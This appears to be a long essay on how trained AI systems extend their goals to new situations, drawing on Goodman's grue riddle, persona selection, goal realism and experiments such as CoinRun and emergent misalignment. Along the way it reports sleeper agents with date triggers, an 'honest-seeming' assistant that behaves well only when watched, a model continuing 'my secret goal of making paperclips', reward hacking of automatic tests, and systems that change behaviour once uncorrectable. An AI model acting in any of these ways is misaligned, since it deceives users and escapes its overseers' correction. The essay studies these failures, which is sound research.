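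None of this removes the riddle. If every bag so far was emptied before *t*, the data also fit the overhypothesis that bags are uniform when emptied before *t* and mixed otherwise. The model leaves out this overhypothesis because its two numbers cannot express it. It can handle a shape that was not in its data, but only because the researchers assume it will classify the new shape *as* a shape. Kemp and colleagues accept that some overhypotheses must be innate, and hope to move these to a higher level, where they are simple or general enough to be plausibly innate.

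### Human text as a record of projections

A language model first learns, in *pretraining*, to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection written mostly by people. Much of this text extends old words to new cases. A recipe implies how the next loaf will turn out, and a judge decides whether a rule about carriages covers cars. To predict such text well, the model has to learn which extensions people make. The collection also contains the word "grue", but mostly in the work of philosophers, who themselves predict that future emeralds will be green.

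What the network learns in pretraining acts as the prior for later training. A learner trained only on a game's pixels has no basis for treating coins as more important than walls. Human text contains a relevant overhypothesis, that objects placed in a game for the player to touch are usually the goal of the level. A system that has learned this could favour "get the coin" over "reach the right-hand end". Goodman's basic rule, simplicity and naturalness all leave that choice open.

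Zack Davis, who criticized the picture of the teal lines and black shapes, argues that in practice developers need not understand the structure of human values as long as systems learn mainly from human data. They can train a network on valuable data and get more data like it. Under an older approach, developers would have written the values down and risked forgetting one. A designer who left out people's dislike of boredom, for instance, might get a future in which one pleasant experience repeats forever. Examples of human life reflect that dislike even if nobody remembers to list it.

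Davis supports this view with *constitutional AI*, a method in which a language model, instead of a person, rates another model's answers during training. If a system's understanding of good answers were as unpredictable as the picture suggests, the method should fail badly, yet he says it works better than human ratings. One explanation is that the rating model learned the intended concept from human text. Davis does not claim to know that this explanation is right, and he worries about what happens when training pushes too hard towards whatever the rating model has learned.

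### Selecting a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a more specific account of how later training uses what a network learns in pretraining. Predicting stories, speeches and online arguments requires modelling people with beliefs and aims, so the network learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*. Developers then reward the kinds of answers they want in *post-training*. On this account, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and each example is evidence about what sort of character would answer that way. Anthropic's shorter statement of the idea, *Persona selection model*, describes the Assistant before post-training as pure role-play and argues that this basic picture remains true afterwards.

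The account relies on an inductive bias toward reusing what a network has already learned. A network that can simulate people with all kinds of goals has most of what it needs to behave like a helpful person, so adapting that ability should be easier than building a new source of goals. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a pattern in models' internal activity that tracks how much a model is behaving like an assistant. Before post-training, the same pattern tracked helpful human characters such as professionals. However, Marks and colleagues warn that patterns reused from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

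If the account is right, the rivals to the intended goal are the characters that fit the training, rather than all the goals that fit it. This is a strong reason to doubt that a system would learn the character of someone who is kind until the start of 2030 and cruel from then on, since human text contains few such people. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that a system would learn the character of someone who is polite to the boss and rude to the waiter. That person also behaves well in one set of situations and badly in another, but the pattern is familiar and people routinely project it.

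### Whether our practice has to be reliable

Philosophers have objected to entrenchment since Goodman proposed it. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* accepts his case against other solutions to the riddle but argues that his own is also inadequate. An obvious complaint is that a record of past projections doesn't show whether people were right to make them. A community that had always projected "grue" could apply the same rule and expect blue emeralds.

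*Goodman and the Project of a Constructional Definition of “Valid Induction”* interprets Goodman's rule as part of a definition of valid induction. Goodman was not trying to prove that our projections will succeed. On this reading, the definition has to preserve our inductive practice as far as possible, so it must keep entrenchment even if psychologists discover which groupings people naturally prefer to project.

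The complaint matters less to the designer of an AI system than to a scientist, who wants predictions that come true. A designer who asks for a "helpful" assistant wants it to apply the word to new cases as people would, so matching human practice is a large part of success, even if people are poor at predicting the color of emeralds.

But human data does not cover every case. For example, people have little practice in deciding what counts as free consent when the adviser is a machine more persuasive than any person. The network also has to generalize beyond the data it has. Text written before *t* fits both "people call emeralds green" and "people call them green until *t*". A network that learns the first must have some bias of its own, perhaps towards simplicity. A learner can therefore learn a great deal about our concepts from human data, but only if it already generalizes somewhat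 as we do.

### Understanding a goal without having it

A language model could have a very accurate concept of what its users want and use it only to predict or manipulate them. Understanding an aim doesn't require sharing it, and a novelist can understand a murderer well enough to write one without wanting to kill anybody. Pretraining gives a model no more reason to adopt the hero's aims than the villain's, since it has to predict the words of both.

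Defenders of the persona account can reply that post-training supplies the motivation by making one character the source of the system's actions. This works only if nothing outside that character has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether anything does. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, it resembles an operating system, which runs the character but has no aims of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters to keep the user engaged. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

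One of their experiments shows why the matter is hard to settle. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, a passage in which a *user* was about to flip a coin to choose the model's next task, with heads meaning a probability problem and tails meaning helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently gave its preferred outcome a higher probability. Before post-training, the same model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

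The Assistant was not speaking in these passages, so its preferences had affected someone else's text. This counts somewhat against the view that the network only simulates each speaker faithfully. It is also far from showing an alien agent, since the preference was the Assistant's own. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle which view is right. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that the effect of alignment techniques that work by shaping the persona depends on how much of the behaviour the persona explains, which is still an open question.

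### Liars, actors and fictional machines

Even if the character explains all of a system's behaviour, developers may select the wrong character. Human text describes many flatterers, spies and employees who behave well only when their manager is watching. "Honest assistant" and "assistant who pretends to be honest" can fit the same examples equally well, and both concepts are familiar, so entrenchment does not exclude the second. The data might still favour the first if people who are helpful in thousands of small matters are usually sincere. That would be a learned overhypothesis about people, and it would help only to the extent that it also holds for an AI system.

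The system also learns that the Assistant is an AI, and human writing offers worse examples for that role. Many of the best-known machines in fiction turn on people, as HAL 9000 does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock example from stories and essays about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded it. Because the opening words presupposed a secret goal, the result does not show that the model had one, but it does show that the model drew on such writing for a plausible answer.

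Developers can change the record by adding to it. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, in which adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text produced better-behaved assistants, and adding more descriptions of malign AI produced worse-behaved ones. Marks and colleagues recommend writing new stories about admirable AI systems, especially for traits that few human or fictional characters have, such as being comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory. But this gives up some of the advantage that Davis described, because developers can't rely on people having already recorded the right behaviour for those traits. They have to decide what it is and write the examples themselves.

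### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human vocabulary. Marks and colleagues mention networks that learned superhuman chess, shogi and Go from random starting points, with no human games to copy. If developers focus more on rewarding success at tasks, the concepts learned from text could matter less. A commenter on *The persona selection model* raises this possibility by citing *AI 2027*, a forecast in which reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining and distorts the model's earlier character.

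How much later training adds is unclear. Some developers think it mostly draws out abilities the network already has. As evidence for this view, Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, which found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pretraining text. But they also cite a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues, in which small language models appeared to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

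The amount of reinforcement learning may matter less than what it rewards. Suppose that pretraining makes "do what the user wants" a million times as probable as "pass the automatic tests". Training in which both goals earn the same reward does not change these odds. But if an episode rewards a trick that passes the tests without helping the user, and the trick is twice as probable under the second goal, the odds halve. Twenty such episodes would cancel the advantage, because 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. The numbers are invented, and real training does not follow Bayes' theorem exactly, but it would not take many rewards for the wrong behavior to outweigh even a strong preference learned from human text. Davis expects this danger to grow as more capability comes from reinforcement learning, and thinks that a misspecified reward could eventually be fatal.

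Marks and colleagues agree that scaling up post-training gives a system more opportunity to develop aims that belong to no character. In February 2026, they wrote that their impression, which was not based on measurement, was that their account had not become worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, although developers had greatly expanded post-training that year. They also point out that new pretraining text includes more and more material about earlier AI assistants, which gives later systems a ready-made character to build on. A new system would then learn partly from descriptions of how earlier systems behaved, including any bad habits that people wrote about.

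## The view that there is no hidden goal to identify

The views discussed so far differ on what, if anything, favours the intended goal, but they all rest on the assumption that a trained system has a definite goal for an observer to find. Belrose and Pope reject that assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They think training gives a network many habits, each active in certain contexts, which people may then find it convenient to sum up by saying the system has a goal. They call this view *goal reductionism*. Its opposite, *goal realism*, holds that a system's goal is a separate fact about it that explains its behaviour.

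An agent in the coin game, for example, might have learned to run right on open ground, jump when a pit is near, and touch a coin that is close by. A realist will ask whether this agent really wants the coin or the right-hand end. A reductionist will answer that there is nothing more to the agent's goal than these habits and how they interact. Both of the realist's descriptions fit the agent's behavior while the coin stays at the right-hand end, but perhaps neither will fit if somebody moves it.

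### Goal slots

Realism would be plausible if systems had what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", separate from a "goal-achieving engine" that pursues whatever is in the slot. A traditional chess program comes close to this. One part searches through possible moves and another scores the resulting positions. If a programmer reversed the scores, the program would search just as effectively for ways to lose.

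Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce such a design, and cite Beren Millidge's argument that a specialized network uses fewer resources. An engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present one, and it could not take shortcuts that work only for that goal. This argument is weaker for general-purpose assistants, because their users give them many different tasks and training therefore rewards the ability to pursue many goals.

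Even an explicit inner objective may describe a system's behaviour badly. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation. A trained classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the system considered vastly more plans, they expect it would pick one that exploits a quirk in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it would blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because training on ordinary medical plans would not lead the classifier to give blackmail an extremely low estimate.

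The example shows that "minimize lawsuits" could be written into a system that doesn't pursue this aim flexibly. It is less reassuring about safety, since a patient who never gets an operation may die. The claim about which plans would get extreme scores is itself a prediction about inputs unlike any the classifier was trained on.

### Counting marbles instead of lamps

Whether goals explain behaviour also matters for the argument that wrong goals are probable because there are so many of them. Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) restricts the principle of indifference so that it gives equal probabilities only to possibilities at the most basic level of explanation.

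Suppose someone draws a marble from a bag containing only red, blue and green ones, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. Applying indifference to the lamp's two states gives a probability of 1/2 that it is on, while applying it to the marble's three possible colours gives 1/3. Huemer considers 1/3 correct because the marble's colour explains the lamp's state.

Belrose and Pope attack goal realism because, combined with this rule, it would justify counting goals and so rescue the argument about wrong goals. Belrose later called that part of the essay "an argument in the alternative". People who reject indifference reasoning altogether don't need it.

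They may have conceded too much, because Huemer's rule doesn't clearly favour counting goals even if goals are real. In another of his examples, scientists put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. Huemer gives a probability of 0.025 that the brain is in pain, rather than the 1/3 we would get by treating the three kinds of feeling as equally likely, because the brain's physical state explains its feelings. A network's parameters likewise explain whatever goal it has, so a realist who follows Huemer should count parameter settings. The random networks that Mingard and colleagues sampled suggest that such a count favours simple functions.

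### Flies and black dots

Philosophers have long argued about whether selection can give a creature a definite aim. Jerry Fodor's example was a frog that snaps at flies. Where its ancestors lived, the small black dots that moved past were usually flies, so snapping at the dots usually meant catching flies. The question is whether the frog aims at flies, at small black dots, or at "flies or airgun pellets". Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because one can always add another "or" to the description of the aim that would have made no difference in the past.

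Fodor was criticizing theories that explain what a mental state is about by its biological function, roughly what natural selection selected it for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that such theories have to allow for mistakes. A person who takes a crumpled piece of paper in the wind for a cat is mistaken because the thought is about a cat. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if it aims at flies, but not if it aims at small black dots. Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine which it aims at, since the frog eats the same number of flies either way. Similarly, when an agent in the coin game runs past a moved coin, whether it has failed or succeeded depends on whether its goal is the coin or the right-hand end.

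Fodor eventually turned this into an objection to Darwin's theory itself. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and biologists say natural selection favoured them for the pumping. But the pumping and the noise always occurred together, so Fodor thought the theory could not support this claim.

In *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, Rosenberg (2012) draws the opposite conclusion from the same argument. He says that nature never selects *for* anything. It only eliminates what does badly, so any harmless trait can survive, including the bizarre ones a student of Goodman might invent. Biologists can still explain why blood carries oxygen: animals whose blood bound oxygen poorly would have died out, but animals whose blood bound it well without being red would not have. Chemistry and local conditions make both claims true, so the explanation needs no further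 fact about which trait was selected for. Rosenberg infers that no theory of the mind has to say what the frog really aims at.

His example of linked genes also fits the coin game well. A harmful gene can spread because it is next to a useful one on the same chromosome, and selection can remove it only after the chromosome breaks between them. The coin and the right-hand wall are linked in the same way until someone moves the coin. Designers can choose where to put coins, just as biologists can choose where to cut chromosomes.

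Belrose and Pope use Rosenberg's reply to argue that the task of training is easier than many people suppose, because training only has to make a system behave properly in the situations it is likely to meet, not give it a precise inner goal. Not every philosopher accepts that aims are so indefinite. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, agrees that existing accounts fail to solve Fodor's problem but proposes a new theory of function that is meant to solve it. Rosenberg goes further than most reductionists need to, since he denies that any mental state is truly about anything. One can think that a frog's aim is vague and still accept that people want things such as lunch.

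### "Plus" and "quus"

Unlike a frog, a person can tell us what they are aiming at and what they mean. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that this helps less than one would expect. He presented the argument as one he found in reading Ludwig Wittgenstein, and scholars still dispute whether Wittgenstein held it.

Suppose that someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the correct answer is 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise, so every sum the person has ever done fits both rules. The sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way, so it does not help that the person might remember learning to add by counting two heaps of marbles together. The person's tendency to answer "125"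 does not settle the question either, because people also tend to make mistakes, and they have no tendency to give any answer for numbers too long to read.

This resembles grue, but Goodman's question is about evidence, while Kripke's is about meaning. Goodman assumed that "green" and "grue" have definite meanings and asked which to project. If someone digs up an emerald after *t*, its colour will show which prediction was right. Kripke's sceptic grants that we know every fact about the person's past behaviour and thoughts, and still asks what makes it true that the person meant "plus" all along. More evidence therefore wouldn't help. Simplicity wouldn't either, because it can help us choose between two hypotheses only if some fact already makes one of them true.

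In the coin game, asking what the agent will do if we move the coin is like asking Goodman's question, and anyone can find out by moving it. Asking which goal the agent had while the coin was always at the right-hand end is closer to Kripke's question, and a reductionist can reply that there may have been no fact about which goal it had.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

We could not determine the agent's goal from its behaviour alone, even if we moved the coin in every possible way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. They were studying how to work out what people want, but the proof applies to any agent.

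They describe behaviour using three functions. A *policy* π gives the agent's action in each situation. A *reward function* *R* scores each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. A *planner* *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and represents how well or badly the agent pursues what it wants. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if

*p*(*R*) = π

Any reward function can fit a policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π. Here are five ways to split the policy of an agent that always gets the coin, wherever it is, into a planner and a reward function.

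| What the agent wants | How it plans | In words |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Well | It wants the coin and is good at getting it |
| To avoid the coin | As badly as possible | It hates the coin and always fails to avoid it |
| Nothing | It ignores its reward | It simply makes these moves |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | It takes the best-scoring move at each step | Every move is its own reward |
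| Not to make the moves it makes | It takes the worst-scoring move at each step | It regrets every move |

The last three are degenerate, since they would fit any agent equally well and show nothing about what it is trying to do. One would expect a preference for simplicity to exclude them, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, and the argument has three steps:

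1. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the agent, and suppose that it takes 10,000 bits to describe. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so a program can produce the policy with hardly any further bits.
2. A short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For example, "want nothing and follow this policy" might add 50 bits. The degenerate pair then takes at most about 10,050 bits, so no other pair can be much simpler.
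3. Any pair can be reversed by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged and the description is hardly longer. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language because a contrived one could make any pair the shortest, as with grue. Even if the measure of simplicity includes running time, it does not exclude the degenerate pairs.

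Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify each way the person is irrational, and by how much. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't determine what counts as a mistake, because people judge this differently. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If this argument is right, a simplicity prior would favour the degenerate accounts.

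This view may not be right for a competent game-playing agent. "Want the coin and plan well" could be the shortest pair of goal and planner, with the degenerate pairs up to 50 bits longer. A gap of that size is negligible under the theorem, but a prior of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, where *K* is a pair's length in bits, turns 50 bits into odds of about 10<sup>15</sup> to 1. It is harder to dismiss the pair in which the agent hates the coin and plans as badly as possible, because that pair only adds two minus signs, which take few bits.

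The five accounts in the table predict the same behaviour in every situation, so an observer who only wants to predict this agent can ignore the differences. Belrose and Pope similarly say that a change of goal would have no practical consequences if it didn't change behaviour in any scenario. But the differences matter to an assistant that has to work out what somebody wants and then provide it. An assistant that accepted the second account would hide the coin. The differences could also matter to developers who improve a system's planning, because an agent that hated the coin would start to avoid it once it planned well. A reductionist can reply that the improved system has a new policy, which the developers would have to test anyway.

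### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* that cannot come from observation alone. These concern what agents are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose an option more often the more valuable it is to them. This assumption excludes the agent that hates the coin, but it misleads the observer when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who always leaves too late for the train would appear to want to miss it. The weaker assumption that people are close to noisily rational allows the observer to learn their particular biases from data.

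People must already share some such assumptions, because they often agree about what another person wants and when that person is being foolish. For a trained system, designers could assume that training made it competent at whatever it is pursuing. This excludes the coin-hater, but it doesn't help with the original problem, because an agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end was equally competent at reaching the coin and reaching that end.

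An observer can also look at how the agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, having inferred from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a program, code that worked out her chances from the cards would suggest she wanted the money, while code that worked them out from Bob's manner would suggest she wanted Bob. But this works only if the observer knows what the variables in the code stand for, and the same problem arises for evidence from inside a network.

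### The riddle without goals

The main reply to reductionism is that Goodman's riddle applies to predictions about behaviour even if there is no hidden goal. The riddle arises for emeralds, which have no goals. "The agent will go to the coin wherever it is" and "the agent will go to the right-hand end wherever the coin is" describe only behaviour, and both fit everything that happened in training. The prediction that the agent will run back to the start if the coin has moved fits it too. Similarly, examples set in 2023 were no evidence against the rule that Anthropic's sleeper agents had for 2024, whether or not the agents had a hidden goal.

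Belrose and Pope say their view makes it easy to predict a system's goals, because training leads a network to imitate its data. If the data illustrate the pursuit of some goal, the network's behaviour will fit a similar description. They regard reinforcement learning as a form of imitation too, in which the system copies its better-rewarded attempts. But the data in the coin game illustrate two goals. Belrose and Pope accept that training data can contain conflicting patterns and that it is an open question which of them will prevail in unfamiliar situations, so their view leaves most of what the designers wanted to know unanswered.

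Huemer's paper suggests a further difficulty for anyone who treats behaviour as the most basic level. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, hold that laws of nature are only summaries of particular events. Huemer argues that if they are right, indifference applies to sequences of events, and then the past is no guide to the future. Suppose an agent has gone to a moved coin in 98 levels in a row. If every possible sequence of "goes to the coin" and "doesn't" had the same prior probability, the probability that it will go to the coin in the next level is still 1/2. If the agent instead has a fixed underlying chance of going to the coin, and every value of that chance was equally probable beforehand, the probability is (98 + 1) / (98 + 2), or 0.99.

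Reductionists can avoid this result by rejecting indifference, as Belrose and Pope do. They can also point out that an agent's behaviour is caused by its parameters, which are not a goal and stay the same from one level to the next. This is a good answer, but it means the observer is again inferring something hidden from behaviour. It also doesn't rule out grue-like habits, which fixed parameters could produce just as well. Huemer sets "grue-like" predicates aside at the start of his paper, so his 0.99 depends on having already chosen an ordinary description of what the agent did.

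Belrose and Pope reply that researchers can study behaviour in a way they cannot study hidden goals. Researchers can change the training data, retrain the system, and see which habits prevail in new situations. In Belrose and Pope's view, realism leads only to unfalsifiable speculation about an "inner actress" with alien motives.

This is a fair criticism of hypotheses that predict the same behaviour as a rival in every situation, like the one about the agent that hates the coin. Most claims about hidden goals make predictions that differ from their rivals'. For example, the claim that the agent wants to reach the right-hand end predicts that it will run past a moved coin, and a realist can test this as easily as a reductionist. Some claims about behaviour are also as hard to test as any claim about goals. The claim that a system will behave differently once nobody can correct it does not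 mention a goal, but developers cannot safely create that situation to test it.

The two views lead to different expectations. After seeing an agent run past one moved coin, a realist may expect it to head for the right-hand end in every level, and to find new routes when the old ones are blocked. A reductionist will be less surprised if it goes right in some levels, turns back for the coin in others, and gets stuck against a wall in a few. If the agent does get around unfamiliar obstacles and reach the right-hand end every time, "it wants to get to the right-hand end" will predict its moves better than a list of its habits in training. A reductionist can accept that summary too, and would then have the same reason as a realist to worry about what else the agent will do to get there.

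## Which goals trained systems have in fact carried into new situations

However one defines a goal, researchers can train a system in situations where two descriptions of its behaviour agree, then test it where they differ to see which one still fits. They first did this with small game-playing agents in 2021 and 2022, and have since done it with language models.

### The coin, the wall and "move right"

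Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, the game in the coin example, and then tested it with the coin in a random place that it could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, though it sometimes picked up the coin on the way. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also tried an invisible coin, and the agent earned almost the same reward as with a visible one, so it was probably just running into coins that lay in its path.

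Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. They separated runs in which an agent reached the end without the coin from runs in which it died or got stuck, because only the first kind suggests a wrong goal. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of random levels rose. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) cites this result as showing that 2% is enough to prevent the failure in this game.

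Shah and colleagues ran a version that also tests for a grue-like goal. They trained an agent with the coin always somewhere in the last fifth of the level, then tested it with coins placed anywhere. The goal "get the coin if it is in the last fifth, and otherwise run to the end" fitted the training as well as "get the coin" did, but the agent went for coins throughout the level. A little variety in the coin's position during training was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal rather than the natural proxy of running to the end, or the grue-like combination of the two.

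In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues examined the two parts of the original agent's network, the *actor*, which chooses the moves, and the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The two parts seem to have picked up different proxies, even though training uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's moves. The team showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the actor kept going right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

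In training, "go to the coin", "go to the wall" and "move right" required the same moves. Moving the coin ruled out "go to the coin", and an observer who stopped there could reasonably have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the end of the level. A second change showed that this was wrong too, at least for the actor, the part of the agent that chose the moves. The result also suggests that a critic with the right values might not have been enough to correct the agent, because the actor had not learned to pursue what its critic rated highly.

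The same team found other proxies in maze games. One agent, trained with cheese always in the top right corner, kept going there after the cheese had moved. Another learned to fetch a yellow gem from random places. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it nearly always went to the star, so it had projected the colour and not the shape.

A third agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned reward for opening chests with keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it already had. The team suggests that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned reward for opening a chest.

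Koch and colleagues also tried to calculate whether behaviour of this kind shows a goal. They compared two explanations of a path through a grid. Either the mover is heading for a particular square and makes occasional random moves, or it is a "device" that reacts only to what is directly in front of it. A path to the target's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeker, the same as a path to its new location. A path with a lot of random wandering had a probability of 0.07. This gives a precise way to distinguish having the wrong goal from having none. But the researchers made up the paths to resemble what their agents did, and they considered only single squares and the moving target as goals, so the calculation could not have found a grue-like goal.

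### Following a misleading partner

Shah and colleagues found one failure in an agent that nobody had designed to fail. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world with obstacles, in an order that changed each time. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes led the way, then disappeared at a random point. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

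The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it anyway and did far worse than if it had moved at random, even though its inputs included the reward it was losing. When they instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of ability rather than of its goal.

The goals "copy what the partner shows you" and "visit the spheres in the right order" had led to the same behavior whenever there was a partner. The researchers had also trained the agent to predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner especially prominent in what it learned.

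Another of their agents ended up with a goal somewhere between collecting apples and collecting shields. It earned reward for collecting apples in a grid where monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster, after which shields were useless. It still collected shields at the expense of apples, but less than it would have if it always preferred shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had therefore met situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The first agent's training contained some evidence against shields as a goal, since it sometimes earned reward for an apple and never for a shield, but there was too little of this evidence to correct its behavior.

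An agent that keeps learning can correct a wrong goal only if its mistakes leave it something to learn from. Shah and colleagues studied such an agent in a game that rewarded it for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered.

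### How many revealing levels are enough

These early results suggest that designers should include training situations in which the intended goal and the proxy differ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how common such situations have to be. They built three games in which a mouse moves through a maze. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish. The third is a version of the game with keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels in which the two goals differed, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

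With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, the mouse kept pursuing the proxy until the proxy and the intended goal differed in about 10% of levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game, which weakens the argument that a handful of examples will correct an agent.

Part of the explanation is that rare levels hardly affect the average score. Suppose the best total reward in any level is 1, and the goals call for different behavior in 1% of levels. A mouse that gets nothing in those levels loses only 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best average, it can produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it shows only that this outcome is possible.

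Their remedy relies on *regret*, the most reward an agent could have got in a level minus the reward it got. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is as high as 1 when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese, and nobody has to guess the proxy in advance. The team proves that if an agent's worst regret is within some small amount ε of the lowest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the levels that the adversary could choose.

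Real adversaries did worse than the ideal one, but usually better than ordinary training. In the corner game, every version prevented the failure when 1% of levels separated the goals. The most advanced version edited levels as well as reusing them, and calculated exactly how much reward was available in each. It worked in all three games at any share of such levels above zero.

But designers seldom know the best possible reward. When the same adversary had to estimate that reward from the agent's best score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game. The agent had hardly ever done well in the revealing levels, so the adversary probably underestimated the reward available there.

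When no training level separated the goals, an adversary helped only if its edits could create one that did. The method also works only if the reward is correct in the levels it finds. Above all, the guarantee covers only situations that the adversary can build. A grue-like goal that matches the intended one in all of those situations produces no regret there, so the adversary cannot detect it.

### What models learned from insecure code

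Language models start with many more concepts than these game agents, so they have more ways to extend the same examples. In 2022, Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a computer evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as *x* + *y* − 3. In each example, the computer asked for the unknown values before it answered. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "always ask something before answering". Gopher followed the second, although its instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known.

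*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a more worrying case, which Betley and colleagues found by accident. They fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws, and the models then responded to general questions in toxic and problematic ways. This result is now known as *emergent misalignment*. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available model for programming. It did not appear when the answers contained secure code, or when the insecure code had an educational purpose.

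The training answers were consistent with three goals, "write insecure code", "harm the user" and "be malicious", and only questions about other subjects could distinguish them. In the educational comparison, the code was also insecure, but the misbehaviour did not spread. What spread seems to have depended on what the code implied about its writer. A person who slips flaws into someone else's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but showing students a flaw gives no reason to think this of a teacher. This fits the persona account of post-training.

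Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and even unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Soligo and colleagues (2026), cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. If so, these networks learn "give harmful advice" more readily than "give harmful advice about medicine only", much as people project "green" rather than "grue". A preference for simple functions could explain this, but in this case it would favor the more harmful rule.

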